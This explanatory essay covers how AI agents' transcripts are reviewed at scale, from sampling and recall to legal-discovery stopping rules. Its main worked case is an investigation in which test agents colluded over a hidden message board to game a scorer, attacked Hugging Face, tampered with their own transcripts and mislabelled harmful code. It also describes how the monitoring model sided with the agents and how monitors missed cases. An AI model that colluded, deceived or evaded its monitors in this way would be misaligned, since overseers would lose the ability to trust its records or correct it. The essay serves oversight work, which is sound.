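# Reviewing AI agents' decision records when there are too many for people to read

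## What AI agents' records contain and why people cannot read them all

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle office work, and several agents often share one job. The software that runs an agent can store whatever the agent takes in or writes, and anything stored this way is a record. People consult records to find out what happened. For example, an auditor may need to know who approved a payment, or an engineer may need to know why a program stopped working.

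Reviewing these records is a new practice. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide for researchers who test AI systems, notes that much of what people know about it is still in blog posts and internal evaluation reports. The main obstacle is that a busy organisation's agents write far more than its staff could read. The staff therefore use other AI systems to flag suspicious records or write summaries. It is still unclear whether this lets people understand the agents' decisions and vouch for them again, or leaves them trusting another system they cannot check.

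### What a transcript holds

The basic unit of review is the transcript, the step-by-step record of one agent's run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists four components of a transcript in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*: the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. When agents work together, the transcript should also include their messages to one another.

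An invented purchase shows how these parts of a record fit together. A chain of clinics needs 40 vaccine refrigerators and leaves the buying to its agents. The buying agent's transcript opens with a staff member's instruction to buy 40 refrigerators, with delivery by 1 March, and to ask the budget agent to approve anything above 50,000 euros. The agent then reasons that it should check delivery dates before it compares prices. It makes a tool call, a short query to a database of suppliers, which returns a table of sixty rows. One supplier, Alder, charges 48,000 euros and delivers in April. Birch charges 58,000 and delivers in February. Cole, near the bottom of the table, charges 52,000 and also delivers in February. In its next piece of reasoning, the agent compares Alder with Birch and leaves Cole out. It then sends the budget agent a message saying that Birch is the only supplier that can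 deliver in time and asking it to approve 58,000 euros. The budget agent approves, and the order goes out.

The refrigerators arrive on time and the outcome looks fine, but the clinics have probably paid 6,000 euros too much. The budget agent's transcript also looks sound. It shows that the agent received a reason, compared the sum with the budget and agreed. To find the fault, a person has to compare the buying agent's message with a single row, more than fifty rows down, in a database result from several steps earlier.

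Purchases like this are realistic. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that AI assistants increasingly review purchase requests at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Real transcripts are much messier than the clinics' one. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a log into the inputs the agent starts with, the loop in which it acts, and the final outputs. The loop may contain a few tool calls or thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents or parallel branches. Logs usually also include metadata such as timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

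Even the instruction can be hard to determine. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's inputs come from several places, so reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can take real work. In the tests they study, inputs come from the test itself, the software around the model and the model's provider. The clinics' buying agent might have had a standing rule from a software vendor to prefer certain suppliers. If the clinics had no copy of that rule, their staff could read every line they had and still misjudge why the agent passed over Cole.

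### The comparison with committee minutes

If a committee of people had bought the refrigerators, it would have left a page of minutes listing who was present, what they decided and perhaps why. A secretary writes minutes after the meeting and leaves out most of what people said, so nobody could go back to the moment when a member skipped a row. An AI agent's records can include both the row and the reasoning that left it out.

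An organisation run by agents could record every step of every decision, and so might be easier to inspect than any organisation run by people. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar argument about AI testing, where evaluators have mostly looked at whether an agent passed or failed. Two runs can end in the same result and differ in ways that matter. An agent that fixes a software bug may have understood the bug, or may have copied the repair from the project's own history. An agent that fails because of a syntax error is less worrying than one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code, yet both score zero. In the logs of a test that simulates airline customer service, Kirgis and colleagues found errors and ambiguities in the tasks that had caused the scores to understate the reliability of leading agents by nearly 50%.

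Minutes are short because someone has already judged what mattered, and the chair who signs them is accountable for them. A transcript has no such selection or signature. A page of honest minutes can be more legible than a complete transcript of a million words, where legibility means how well a person can learn from the record who decided what, and why.

### Existing, findable, understood

For a record to be useful, it must exist, someone must be able to find the part relevant to the question, and someone must be able to understand that part well enough to vouch for the decision. People who praise agents' transparency tend to mean that the records exist, which doesn't guarantee that anyone can find or understand the relevant part.

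A complete record of what an agent did may not exist. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, consider a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents, keeping and processing the data would become impractically expensive, and the data would still be spread across several companies that do not share it. They advise firms to log at a sensible level of detail and concentrate on high-stakes uses, which means giving up on a complete record from the start. The advice is financially reasonable, but a firm that follows it has to guess in advance which steps somebody will later ask about. The records that do exist can also be false. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and found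 that agents had faked some of the tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Finding the right passage is a separate problem, and word searches work poorly. Dubois and colleagues describe 1,247 transcripts in which agents attempted cybersecurity exercises. The agents had done worse than expected, and some low-scoring runs suggested that they were refusing parts of the work. The team searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few cases. But when people read through the results, they found that agents refused in many different wordings, and that some plain refusals contained none of the expected words. A word search would help the clinics even less, because it cannot find their fault, which is something the buying agent did not write.

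A purchasing manager who finds the row with Cole in it still has to decide whether the agent made a mistake. If Cole's refrigerators do not hold the temperature that vaccines need, Birch was the right choice and the message to the budget agent was only badly worded. Srikumar and Nguyen make the same point about their bank, where a person must judge whether a decision flagged by an automated system was defensible or discriminatory. They say this takes knowledge of the field as well as skill at sorting alerts.

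The agent's written reasoning partly helps with this. Kirgis and colleagues regard it as especially important because an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts on them. But the buying agent's reasoning doesn't mention Cole, so the manager cannot tell whether the agent missed the row or rejected the supplier for a reason it didn't write down. If she vouches for the purchase, she is claiming that the decision was sound, and she needs grounds for that claim that she has checked herself.

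### How long the reading would take

A rough calculation shows how far people are from being able to read every record in full. Its most important assumption is that one long transcript runs to 2 million tokens, which published figures make plausible for demanding tasks. Dubois and colleagues allowed their agents up to 2.5 million tokens a run, and Kirgis and colleagues describe runs with thousands of actions and millions of tokens of reasoning. The calculation also assumes 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English prose, and a working year of 1,800 hours. There is good evidence for the reading speed it uses, 240 words a minute. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute.

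- 2,000,000 tokens × 0.75 = 1,500,000 words
- 1,500,000 words ÷ 240 words a minute = 6,250 minutes, or about 104 hours for one transcript
- 104 hours × 1,300 transcripts ≈ 135,000 hours, or about 75 working years

The 1,300 figure is roughly the number of transcripts METR's investigators had to deal with. METR calls them extremely long but does not give their length, so the 75 years is an illustration, not an estimate for those transcripts.

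This estimate could be too high, because a token budget is a maximum and may count the same text several times, since a model often processes the earlier conversation again at each step. If transcripts were a tenth of the assumed length, each would take about ten hours to read and the whole set seven and a half years. The estimate could also be too low, because Brysbaert's participants were reading ordinary prose. He attributes the faster reading speed for fiction (260 words a minute) than for non-fiction to fiction's shorter words, and transcripts are full of file paths, code and error messages, which are harder to read than either. The estimate also leaves out time for taking notes, checking claims and comparing transcripts.

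Hiring more readers doesn't solve the problem. Seventy-five people could read all the records in a year, but each would know only one seventy-fifth of them. If one person read the records of the clinics' buying agent and another read those of the budget agent, each might find little out of order and miss a problem that involved both agents.

The number of records keeps growing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, gives figures meant to show outsiders how much of the work of building AI is now done by AI. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. Both figures are Anthropic's own counts. A person who spent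 one second on each decision would need over 150 working years to review them all.

Ordinary office staff have the same problem on a smaller scale. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the agents that employees direct interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their own agents produce. They call human attention the bottleneck, and report that employees have started building tools to see what their agents are doing.

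No organisation reads all of its employees' email, and most of what agents write is presumably routine, so leaving most of it unread is not a problem in itself. It becomes a problem when somebody asks a question about the whole record, such as how many purchases went through on the basis of a false reason, because the answer must come from a review that left most of the record unread.

### Measuring a partial review

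Lawyers who search large collections of documents use a few terms to describe how well a search went. Suppose that the clinics' agents have left 1,000 records of purchases and that a reviewer, either a person or a machine, wants to find those in which an agent gave a false reason for its choice. The reviewer picks out 100 records and sets the other 900 aside. Someone who knew the truth about every record could fill in this table.

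| | False reason | No false reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Set aside | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all records that are relevant, meaning that they contain what the reviewer is looking for, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Lawyers also call it richness. *Recall* is the share of the relevant records that the reviewer found, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of the records the reviewer picked that are relevant, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The 900 records that the reviewer set aside form the *discard pile*, and *elusion* is the share of that pile that is relevant, here 10 of 900, or about 1.1%.

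Precision is easy to measure because somebody will normally read the 100 picked records anyway. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on the ten false reasons in the discarded records, which nobody has read. The reviewer has to estimate that number from a sample of the discarded records, and the rarer the fault, the larger the sample has to be.

Elusion can mislead badly as a substitute for recall. Suppose another 1,000 records include only 10 with a false reason, and a reviewer picks out 100 records and catches 2 of the 10. The 900 discarded records then include 8 faulty ones, so elusion is about 0.9%, slightly better than in the table, but recall has dropped from 80% to 20%. A manager told only that 99% of the unread records are clean would not know that the review had missed 8 of the 10 faulty records.

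The purpose of a review determines which measure deserves the most effort. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for agents that delete databases. Such events are rare, so people can easily check each reported case and throw out the false alarms, and low precision wastes some of the reviewer's time. The reviewer should worry mainly about low recall, because a deleted database could go undiscovered if the case is never reported.

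### The choices open to a reviewer

Reviewers can read only some of the records when there are too many to read in full. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing some at random and others deliberately, such as runs that succeeded suspiciously fast, and reading only the beginning and end of some records. Srikumar and Nguyen would give riskier agents more attention, so an agent that checks loan applications would get far more review than one that summarises meetings. A random sample can be used to estimate how often the reasons in the whole collection are false, but it isn't enough to vouch for any particular purchase outside the sample.

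Ranking orders the records without removing any. Software puts those most likely to matter at the top, and people read down the list until they decide to stop. The records below that point are in effect discarded, so the reviewer has to justify where they stopped as well as the ranking.

The remaining choice is to have a machine read everything, as the largest users of agents already do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most pressing cases reach a person. If each case were a single transcript of the length assumed above, reading all 50 in full would take about 5,200 hours a week, the work of about 130 people, so the human reviewers may well be reading extracts or summaries that another AI system prepared.

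## A worked case: six days with 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack

After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, three outside investigators had to review far more transcripts than they could read. They published an account of how they did it and what went wrong.

On 8 July OpenAI started a large test of its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files left there by 13 July. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts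 AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

### The terms of access

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, at the end of July, on 5 and 6 August, and on 15 and 16 August. They published their report on 26 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript.

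OpenAI chose the dates to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, how they tried to conceal their actions, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the investigation as covering only a narrow part of the episode.

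OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. They also admit that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by knowing that the report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, although they stand by their claims. Investigators who read every transcript by hand would have had the same problem.

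The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not question the model behind about 95% of the activity, an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

### Two collections of records

The first collection was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, because the agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces before posting it. After grouping the pieces, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. They managed to decode about 4,500 of the files and opened far fewer.

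Many of the messages were short and very hard to follow. The first message on the board read `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The agent that wrote it had concluded that its task was impossible, because no other part of the program used the output of the faulty code, and was asking for suggestions. Other agents often seemed to understand messages like this immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. A person had to read the transcript of the agent that wrote the message to understand it.

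The second collection was the transcripts, which included the agents' full written reasoning. METR says most were very long, often many millions of tokens. The earlier estimate of 75 working years assumed 2 million tokens per transcript, which may well be too low.

### Finding out what was missing

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more. It selected these roughly 285 by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or the weaknesses the agents exploited. A set chosen this way can contain a lot of relevant material and still leave out most of the agents involved.

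The investigators used the message board to check how much of the relevant activity their set of transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent, an AI system that searches records and writes up conclusions, look for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent found transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI searched again in more detail and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and found transcripts for a quarter of them. Allowing for some transcripts the search had missed, it estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

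For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search. It collected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location followed by "zz", the letters that began the agents' messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set, and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and had an analysis agent search exhaustively for their authors. It found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases. In six more it found the likely author but not the action, and in one it found neither.

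METR concludes that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board that week. Their transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of the board's activity, because some end early and others lost sections when the agent's computing environment reset.

The claim of well over 95% is slightly stronger than the sample can support by itself. If 99 of 100 random messages have a known author, the usual 95% confidence interval for the whole board runs from about 94.5% to nearly 100%. The test also depends on an analysis agent's searches, although a person can easily confirm a match between a message and the command that posted it. A more basic limitation is that a sample from one message board cannot reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators found other channels, including files on outside services, but their scans suggested that these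 carried a small minority of the traffic.

### How the story changed

After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the broader data they wanted, and said they could go ahead without it if the report described the gaps clearly. OpenAI preferred to go ahead because assembling the data would take much longer. By the end of the second visit, the investigators had sorted the messages into basic types and better understood how the agents reasoned about ethics, but they still did not know how well organised the agents were. They submitted a much longer draft on 7 August. If OpenAI and the investigators had stopped there, the published report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

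The third visit changed their account of the whole episode. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, later wrote on X that they learned only during that visit that agents had tampered with their own transcripts, that one agent had directed much of the work, and how the agents' projects fitted together. They reached a decent understanding of many of these points only on the last day.

An incomplete record can mislead careful readers, as it did with the directing agent. In the smaller set of transcripts, the investigators had seen the word "PHASEONE" in messages and in agents' reasoning, and took it for a phase of some large project. They learned from the fuller set that it was an agent's name. This agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work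 that traced back to it.

### Twelve passes through the transcripts

The investigators described twelve kinds of behaviour and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, read the entire set of transcripts once for each. A model that reads records and flags those matching a description is called a monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol read each transcript in sections short enough to process at once. For each section, it listed the most relevant entries, if any, explained what was happening in them, and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5, with a justification.

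Speed was not a problem. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. At the higher rate, one pass through 1,300 transcripts of 2 million tokens each could take as little as six and a half minutes.

After each pass, analysis agents, also built on GPT-5.6 Sol, read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. They searched the transcripts for context and sometimes had a sub-agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. They then reported how common the behaviour was and which cases were most notable.

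The investigators themselves read many of the board's messages and chunks of many transcripts. Analysis agents had picked out most of those chunks, and OpenAI's researchers had pointed out some others. The investigators also read a few chunks at random, the only ones that neither an AI system nor OpenAI had suggested. Greenblatt says they did their best to check the most important claims by hand, and tried to get the analysis agents to set out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to judge.

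The passes varied a great deal in how much they produced and in how much of it anyone read.

| Behaviour | What the pass produced | What the investigators did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | About 700 agents | Used it for the report's main count |
| Tampering with transcripts | At least 96 transcripts with altered tool records, after follow-up | Found that it had missed some cases |
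| Warning people | 10 hits, of which 3 to 6 were real | Reported that no agent went beyond considering it |
| Deceiving people | A few cases, such as harmful code with an innocent label | Reported such deception as rare |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No other major target except OpenAI itself | Read the analysis quickly |
| Large joint projects | Analysis by AI | Had no time to read much of it |
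| Team structures | Analysis by AI | Had no time to read much of it |

The pass to find agents that considered warning people had a precision of 30% to 60%, but this hardly mattered because there were only ten hits to check. Its recall is unknown.

The investigators know a little more about recall in the tampering pass. It missed some tampering, including by the agent that had founded the message board, so METR expects the real figure to be somewhat higher than the 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, mentioned earlier. All the altered records that the investigators saw were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler alterations and found none, but could not rule them out, because a successful alteration would by design be hard to see in a transcript.

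### Errors that people caught, and pages they did not read

Besides missing cases, the analysis agents made other mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, asked to look for anything interesting, made many claims that proved unfounded when checked, though it also found some real conflicts between agents. Another model, which sorted the messages by project, was so unreliable at telling attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer that the investigators merged the two categories.

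The investigators nearly missed the tampering. An earlier pass for deception had not caught it, and they found examples only while following up on that pass. They then wrote a description of tampering and checked every transcript against it. Robin Sloan argues in *digital pantograph* that people who ask a language model to read documents get answers to their questions but miss the new ones they would have thought of by reading. The late discovery partly supports him, since a monitor with a list of behaviours won't look for one that nobody thought to include. But analysis agents did most of the work in this investigation and it still led to a new question, so delegated reading can raise new questions if somebody follows up the results.

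The three investigators had six days and many other things to do, so they did not have enough time to follow up. Their analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand, and often did not highlight the most important findings. At 500 words a page and 240 words a minute, one person would need about 35 hours to read a thousand pages once, without checking anything. That is a tiny fraction of the time needed to read the transcripts, but it was still more than the investigators could spare.

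Some of the report's main conclusions rest on work that nobody checked closely. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tagged their apparent motives for joining. It tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate and that the investigators had no time to inspect the tags in detail. METR's conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer fits the reasoning quoted in the report, but the percentages deserve less confidence than the count of messages.

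Other delegated work was much easier to verify. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators and their analysis agents estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent had happened to see the time. They then hid the known times one by one and compared each with its estimate. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. Stretches with many known times carry more weight in these figures, and the worst estimate was about nine hours out. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which confirmed that the method was accurate to within a few minutes. The investigators could trust these results without trusting the system that produced them because they had correct answers to compare them with, which they lacked for questions of motive or deception.

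### Summaries that took the agents' side

Even where the analysis agents got the facts right, their judgment could be poor. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and labelled the change "isolated diagnostics" to make it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive, and METR calls its account substantially misleading.

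The investigators had a second analysis agent review the same behaviour. It said the first might have overstated how worrying the episode was, partly because the attacking agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Semafor compared this argument to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

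METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators took many anecdotes from its summaries and could not read enough of the transcripts to confirm each one. They worry that their report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' deceptions or make the agents' teamwork sound more impressive than it was. A second review by the same model gave little protection, because both reviews had the same bias.

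### A reviewer that had taken part

GPT-5.6 Sol had also been one of the attackers, and METR estimates that it accounted for about 5% of the activity. It had cooperated at length with other agents on work it knew was unwanted. The investigators then relied on it to tell them what those agents had done. They didn't see it lie to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They also say that reading so many transcripts about agents colluding might have made collusion more likely. Sloan imagines a model that claims to have read all 1.2 million messages and reports finding nothing of note.

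Greenblatt says the team had no strong reason to believe the model would try to sabotage the investigation. That judgment is about how likely sabotage was, so it is compatible with the report's admission that its methods would not have withstood sabotage.

The danger is greatest for findings that something did not happen. A reader who doubts that an agent mislabelled harmful code can look up the passage. But the report also finds that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people, which depends on the monitor flagging such reasoning wherever it occurred. Rereading the flagged passages wouldn't show what the monitor had missed. The investigators acknowledge that their scans could have missed much clearer examples, especially if there were only a few. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that OpenAI's own monitoring had found nothing notable so far. This offers some reassurance,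 but the work was unfinished and came from the company under investigation.

### What three people could have done without AI

METR still considers the use of AI justified, because an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible without it in the time available. It also believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors.

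Both judgments are plausible. Three people reading twelve hours a day for six days would have 216 hours between them. That is enough to read two transcripts at the 104 hours each estimated earlier, or about twenty if the transcripts were a tenth as long. Either way, they could not have counted the 700 attackers or traced who wrote the messages, and would have had little hope of reconstructing several days of events.

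But they might have learned more than those numbers suggest. If 7% of transcripts contain altered tool records, a random twenty would include at least one such transcript about three times in four, and the alterations the investigators later saw were easy to recognise. With only two transcripts, the chance falls to about one in seven. A team with AI could also have read a few transcripts from beginning to end to check what its analysis agents reported.

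Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for low-quality AI output. But he believes the team worked out the overall story and got a fairly good picture of how the agents reasoned on some important topics, including whether they knew their behaviour was unwanted. He expects later cases to be harder, because these agents wrote their reasoning in natural language, were not generally much more capable than people, and were far fewer than in an incident involving agents that run whole companies. He also thinks agents' ability to pursue large unwanted projects is growing faster than AI's usefulness in understanding what they did.

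## Setting the question and gathering a complete record

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which required different kinds of work. They needed a verdict on every transcript to count the attackers, and they had to read some transcripts closely to learn how the agents reasoned. Reviewers who don't first decide what kind of question they are asking can spend weeks gathering evidence that doesn't answer it.

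### Four questions people ask of a record

Most reviews are meant to find out whether a particular fault ever occurred, how common it is, why an agent made a particular decision, or whether there are problems nobody has thought of.

Suppose the clinics' director asks whether an agent has ever paid a supplier that the clinics had banned. One confirmed payment proves that one has, but a "no" is much harder to support because it covers every record, including any that nobody collected. A random sample helps little because even if reviewers find no such payments in 300 purchases, the rate could still be about 1%, or 500 of 50,000 purchases. Reviewers have to search everything, either by comparing all payments with the list of banned suppliers or, for faults that leave no such trace, by having a monitor read every transcript. People then check what the search finds. If it finds nothing, the director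 should also learn how good the search was, for example that it caught 19 of 20 known cases inserted as a test.

If she asks how common false reasons are, the answer is a percentage with a margin of error. Carefully reading a few hundred randomly chosen purchases gives a better estimate than thousands of search results. If a search finds 80 false reasons in 10,000 purchases, the rate is at least 0.8%, but it could be several times higher, depending on how many the search missed.

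Sampling and ranking do little to explain why an agent chose Birch over Cole, because the question concerns a single decision. The reviewer starts from the order and works backwards through the approval, the message to the budget agent, the database results and the standing instructions. A good answer is one that someone else can check against the record, passage by passage. Where the record contains no reason, as with the agent's omission of Cole, the reviewer should report the gap instead of supplying a plausible motive.

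No finding can settle whether something unexpected is wrong, so reviewers can only list what they found and describe where they looked. The best method is for people to read transcripts without a checklist, choosing some at random and others because they look odd. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs of very different lengths and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also suggest giving any automated classifier an "other" category and asking it to explain each use. They mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, in which researchers discovered only later that error messages had revealed the test to the model by showing it a file path containing the word "benchmark".

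Presenting an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another is misleading. For example, if a manager searches for five known faults and finds none, the result covers only those faults and doesn't justify telling the board that the agents are behaving well.

Many questions are also too vague to answer at first. Dubois and colleagues advise starting with a broad question, reading some transcripts, and then narrowing the question to something with visible signs. "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Did it fail because tools were missing?", which a reviewer can check by looking for the error "command not found". The clinics might start with "Are our buying agents honest?" and end with "In how many purchases above 50,000 euros did the buying agent give the budget agent a reason that its own search results contradicted?" From the second question, a reviewer can tell which records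 to read and what to look for in them.

### Writing the rules down before the review

Lawyers have learned to put such decisions in writing. During discovery in an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search millions of files to find them. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law review article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, observes that many discovery disputes arise because the two sides never agreed on what "done" meant. It recommends a written plan that covers how much the review must find, how much statistical uncertainty is acceptable, how common relevant documents seem to be, who will check the results, and what findings would require more review. For a simple case, one page may be enough.

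The clinics' page might contain these rules:

- *What counts as relevant.* Any message in which a buying agent gives the budget agent a reason that its own search results contradict. A true but incomplete reason does not count.
- *Which records.* All purchases above 50,000 euros from January to June, with the transcripts of every agent that took part.
- *When to stop.* When a monitor has read every transcript, people have checked every flag, and a purchasing manager has read 300 random purchases that the monitor did not flag.
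- *What reopens the review.* More than three false reasons among those 300, or a single one behind a purchase of medical equipment.

Writing the definition forces the staff to decide awkward cases early. Under the clinics' definition, the buying agent's message about Birch counts even if Cole's refrigerators later turn out to be unsuitable. If the staff waited to decide until they had forty such messages, they would be tempted to choose whichever definition gave the more comfortable total. If they change the definition later, a dated plan lets other people see that they did. Ahmadia and colleagues value the plan partly as a record, made at the time, that the team acted reasonably.

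There is a good argument against fixing everything in advance. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, decided in 2012, was the first case in which a court expressly approved machine learning for document review. The court doubted that any judge could approve a stopping point before the parties had trained the software and checked its results, because they couldn't see where relevant documents became scarce until then. The Hugging Face investigators similarly noticed the tampering only while following up something else. A team committed to its original list would have ignored it.

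A sensible compromise is to write down at the start what kind of evidence will end the review and who will judge it. The team can then set the numbers after an early random sample has shown roughly how common the fault is. If the question changes after that, the team should date the new version and give the reason for the change.

The plan should also cover events that could undermine a finished review. Ahmadia and colleagues say that a team may have to retest a generative AI tool if the instructions to the model change, the vendor updates the model, or the set of documents changes substantially. The same would apply to a monitor that reads agents' transcripts. They also advise reading a sample of the discarded documents and looking for patterns in what the review missed. If the missed records all came from one agent, for example, that would be a reason to reopen the review even if the overall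 figures looked fine.

### Why a recall target is a poor place to stop

Ahmadia and colleagues call it a misconception that a review is complete once its recall reaches some fixed level, often 75% or 80%, though many people in litigation believe this. A high-value patent case may justify a more thorough search than a routine employment dispute. Recall also doesn't measure wasted work. A review with 95% recall and 10% precision finds nearly every relevant document, but it also returns nine irrelevant documents for each relevant one.

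Their most damaging point is that a team often can't tell whether it has reached its recall target. In their example, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant. The review selects 8,500 documents and discards the rest. The team then reads 1,500 of the discarded documents, which is substantial work, and finds ten relevant ones. The best estimate of recall is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 83%, so a team with a target of 75% couldn't tell whether it had met it. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the total of 10,000 as known when it came from an earlier sample with its own error.

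A recall target is even less suitable when missing one event matters more than finding a hundred others. Suppose the clinics' agents made 100 small overpayments and also sent 900,000 euros to a fraudster. Finding only the fraud would help the clinics much more than finding every overpayment and missing the fraud, but the reviewer's recall would be 1% instead of 99%.

There is little reason to expect reviews to miss serious and minor faults at the same rate, which makes counting each case equally a bigger problem. Small overpayments probably look much alike, so a monitor that detects one will detect most of them. A fraud may look like nothing else in the record, especially if somebody disguised it. High recall on small overpayments therefore provides very little evidence about recall on fraud.

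Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2023 court order in *BCBSM v. Walgreen* with a worksheet for estimating how many documents a review found and missed, and how material they were. An organisation reviewing its agents could go further and write a separate stopping rule for the worst faults. It could search every record for them by two unrelated methods, and continue while the second method kept finding cases the first had missed. One serious case among the discarded records would reopen the review, whatever the estimated recall.

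Such a rule costs more, and it can't guarantee that the search has found everything. American law requires a reasonable search in proportion to the case, and no organisation could afford a perfect one. The plan should name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

### The lawyers who thought they had found three-quarters

A stopping rule covers only the records that somebody has gathered. The obvious way to gather them is to search for words connected with the problem. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports the best-known test of that method. The test used just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that a company had assembled to defend itself in a large lawsuit. The company searched them with STAIRS, an IBM program that could find any word or combination of words in the text.

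Two lawyers who had led the defence wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case and the software turned the requests into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many new searches as they liked. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning that he or she believed the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had set that figure themselves and considered reaching it essential to the defence.

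Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large. They instead drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them.

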